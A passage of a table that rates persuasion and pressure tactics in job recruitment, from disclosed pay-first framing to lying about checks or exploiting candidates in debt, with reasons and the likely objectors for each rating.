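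| Warning about checks that the employer really makes | Acceptable without special notice | The warning is true and its purpose is obvious | People who think warnings make honest candidates stiff |
| Presenting the pay first to encourage a yes | Acceptable if disclosed | Candidates can allow for it and ask about the rest | Employers who say that some order is unavoidable |
| Citing what other candidates chose, with the full figures | Acceptable if disclosed | The figures are informative, but they also add social pressure | Noggle, who thinks such appeals can manipulate without deceiving |
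| Arguing for the job in a separate, unscored conversation | Acceptable if disclosed, and optional | Candidates can skip it at no cost | Recruiters who want to persuade and assess together |
| Using a candidate's own answers to tailor the sales pitch | Only with specific consent and a free alternative | The candidate gave those answers for another purpose | Employers who see this as ordinary attentive recruiting |
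| Testing different persuasive wordings on real candidates | Only with specific consent and a free alternative | It is an experiment on people with a lot at stake | Companies that routinely test their websites this way, and critics who doubt that any candidate can consent freely |
| Applying pressure in a role play, such as a call from an angry customer | Only with specific consent and a free alternative | It may be relevant to the job, but it is unpleasant and easy to abuse | Employers who think a warning spoils the test |
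| Lying about checks, vacancies or the job | Never acceptable | Nobody can make an informed choice from false information | Employers who point out that bluffs may deter faking |
| Faking sympathy to obtain private facts and then scoring them | Never acceptable | It turns the candidate's trust into evidence against them | Employers who say that human interviewers do it too |
| Pressing harder on people who mention debt or illness | Never acceptable | It exploits the people least able to refuse | People who think any offer that a desperate person accepts leaves them better off |
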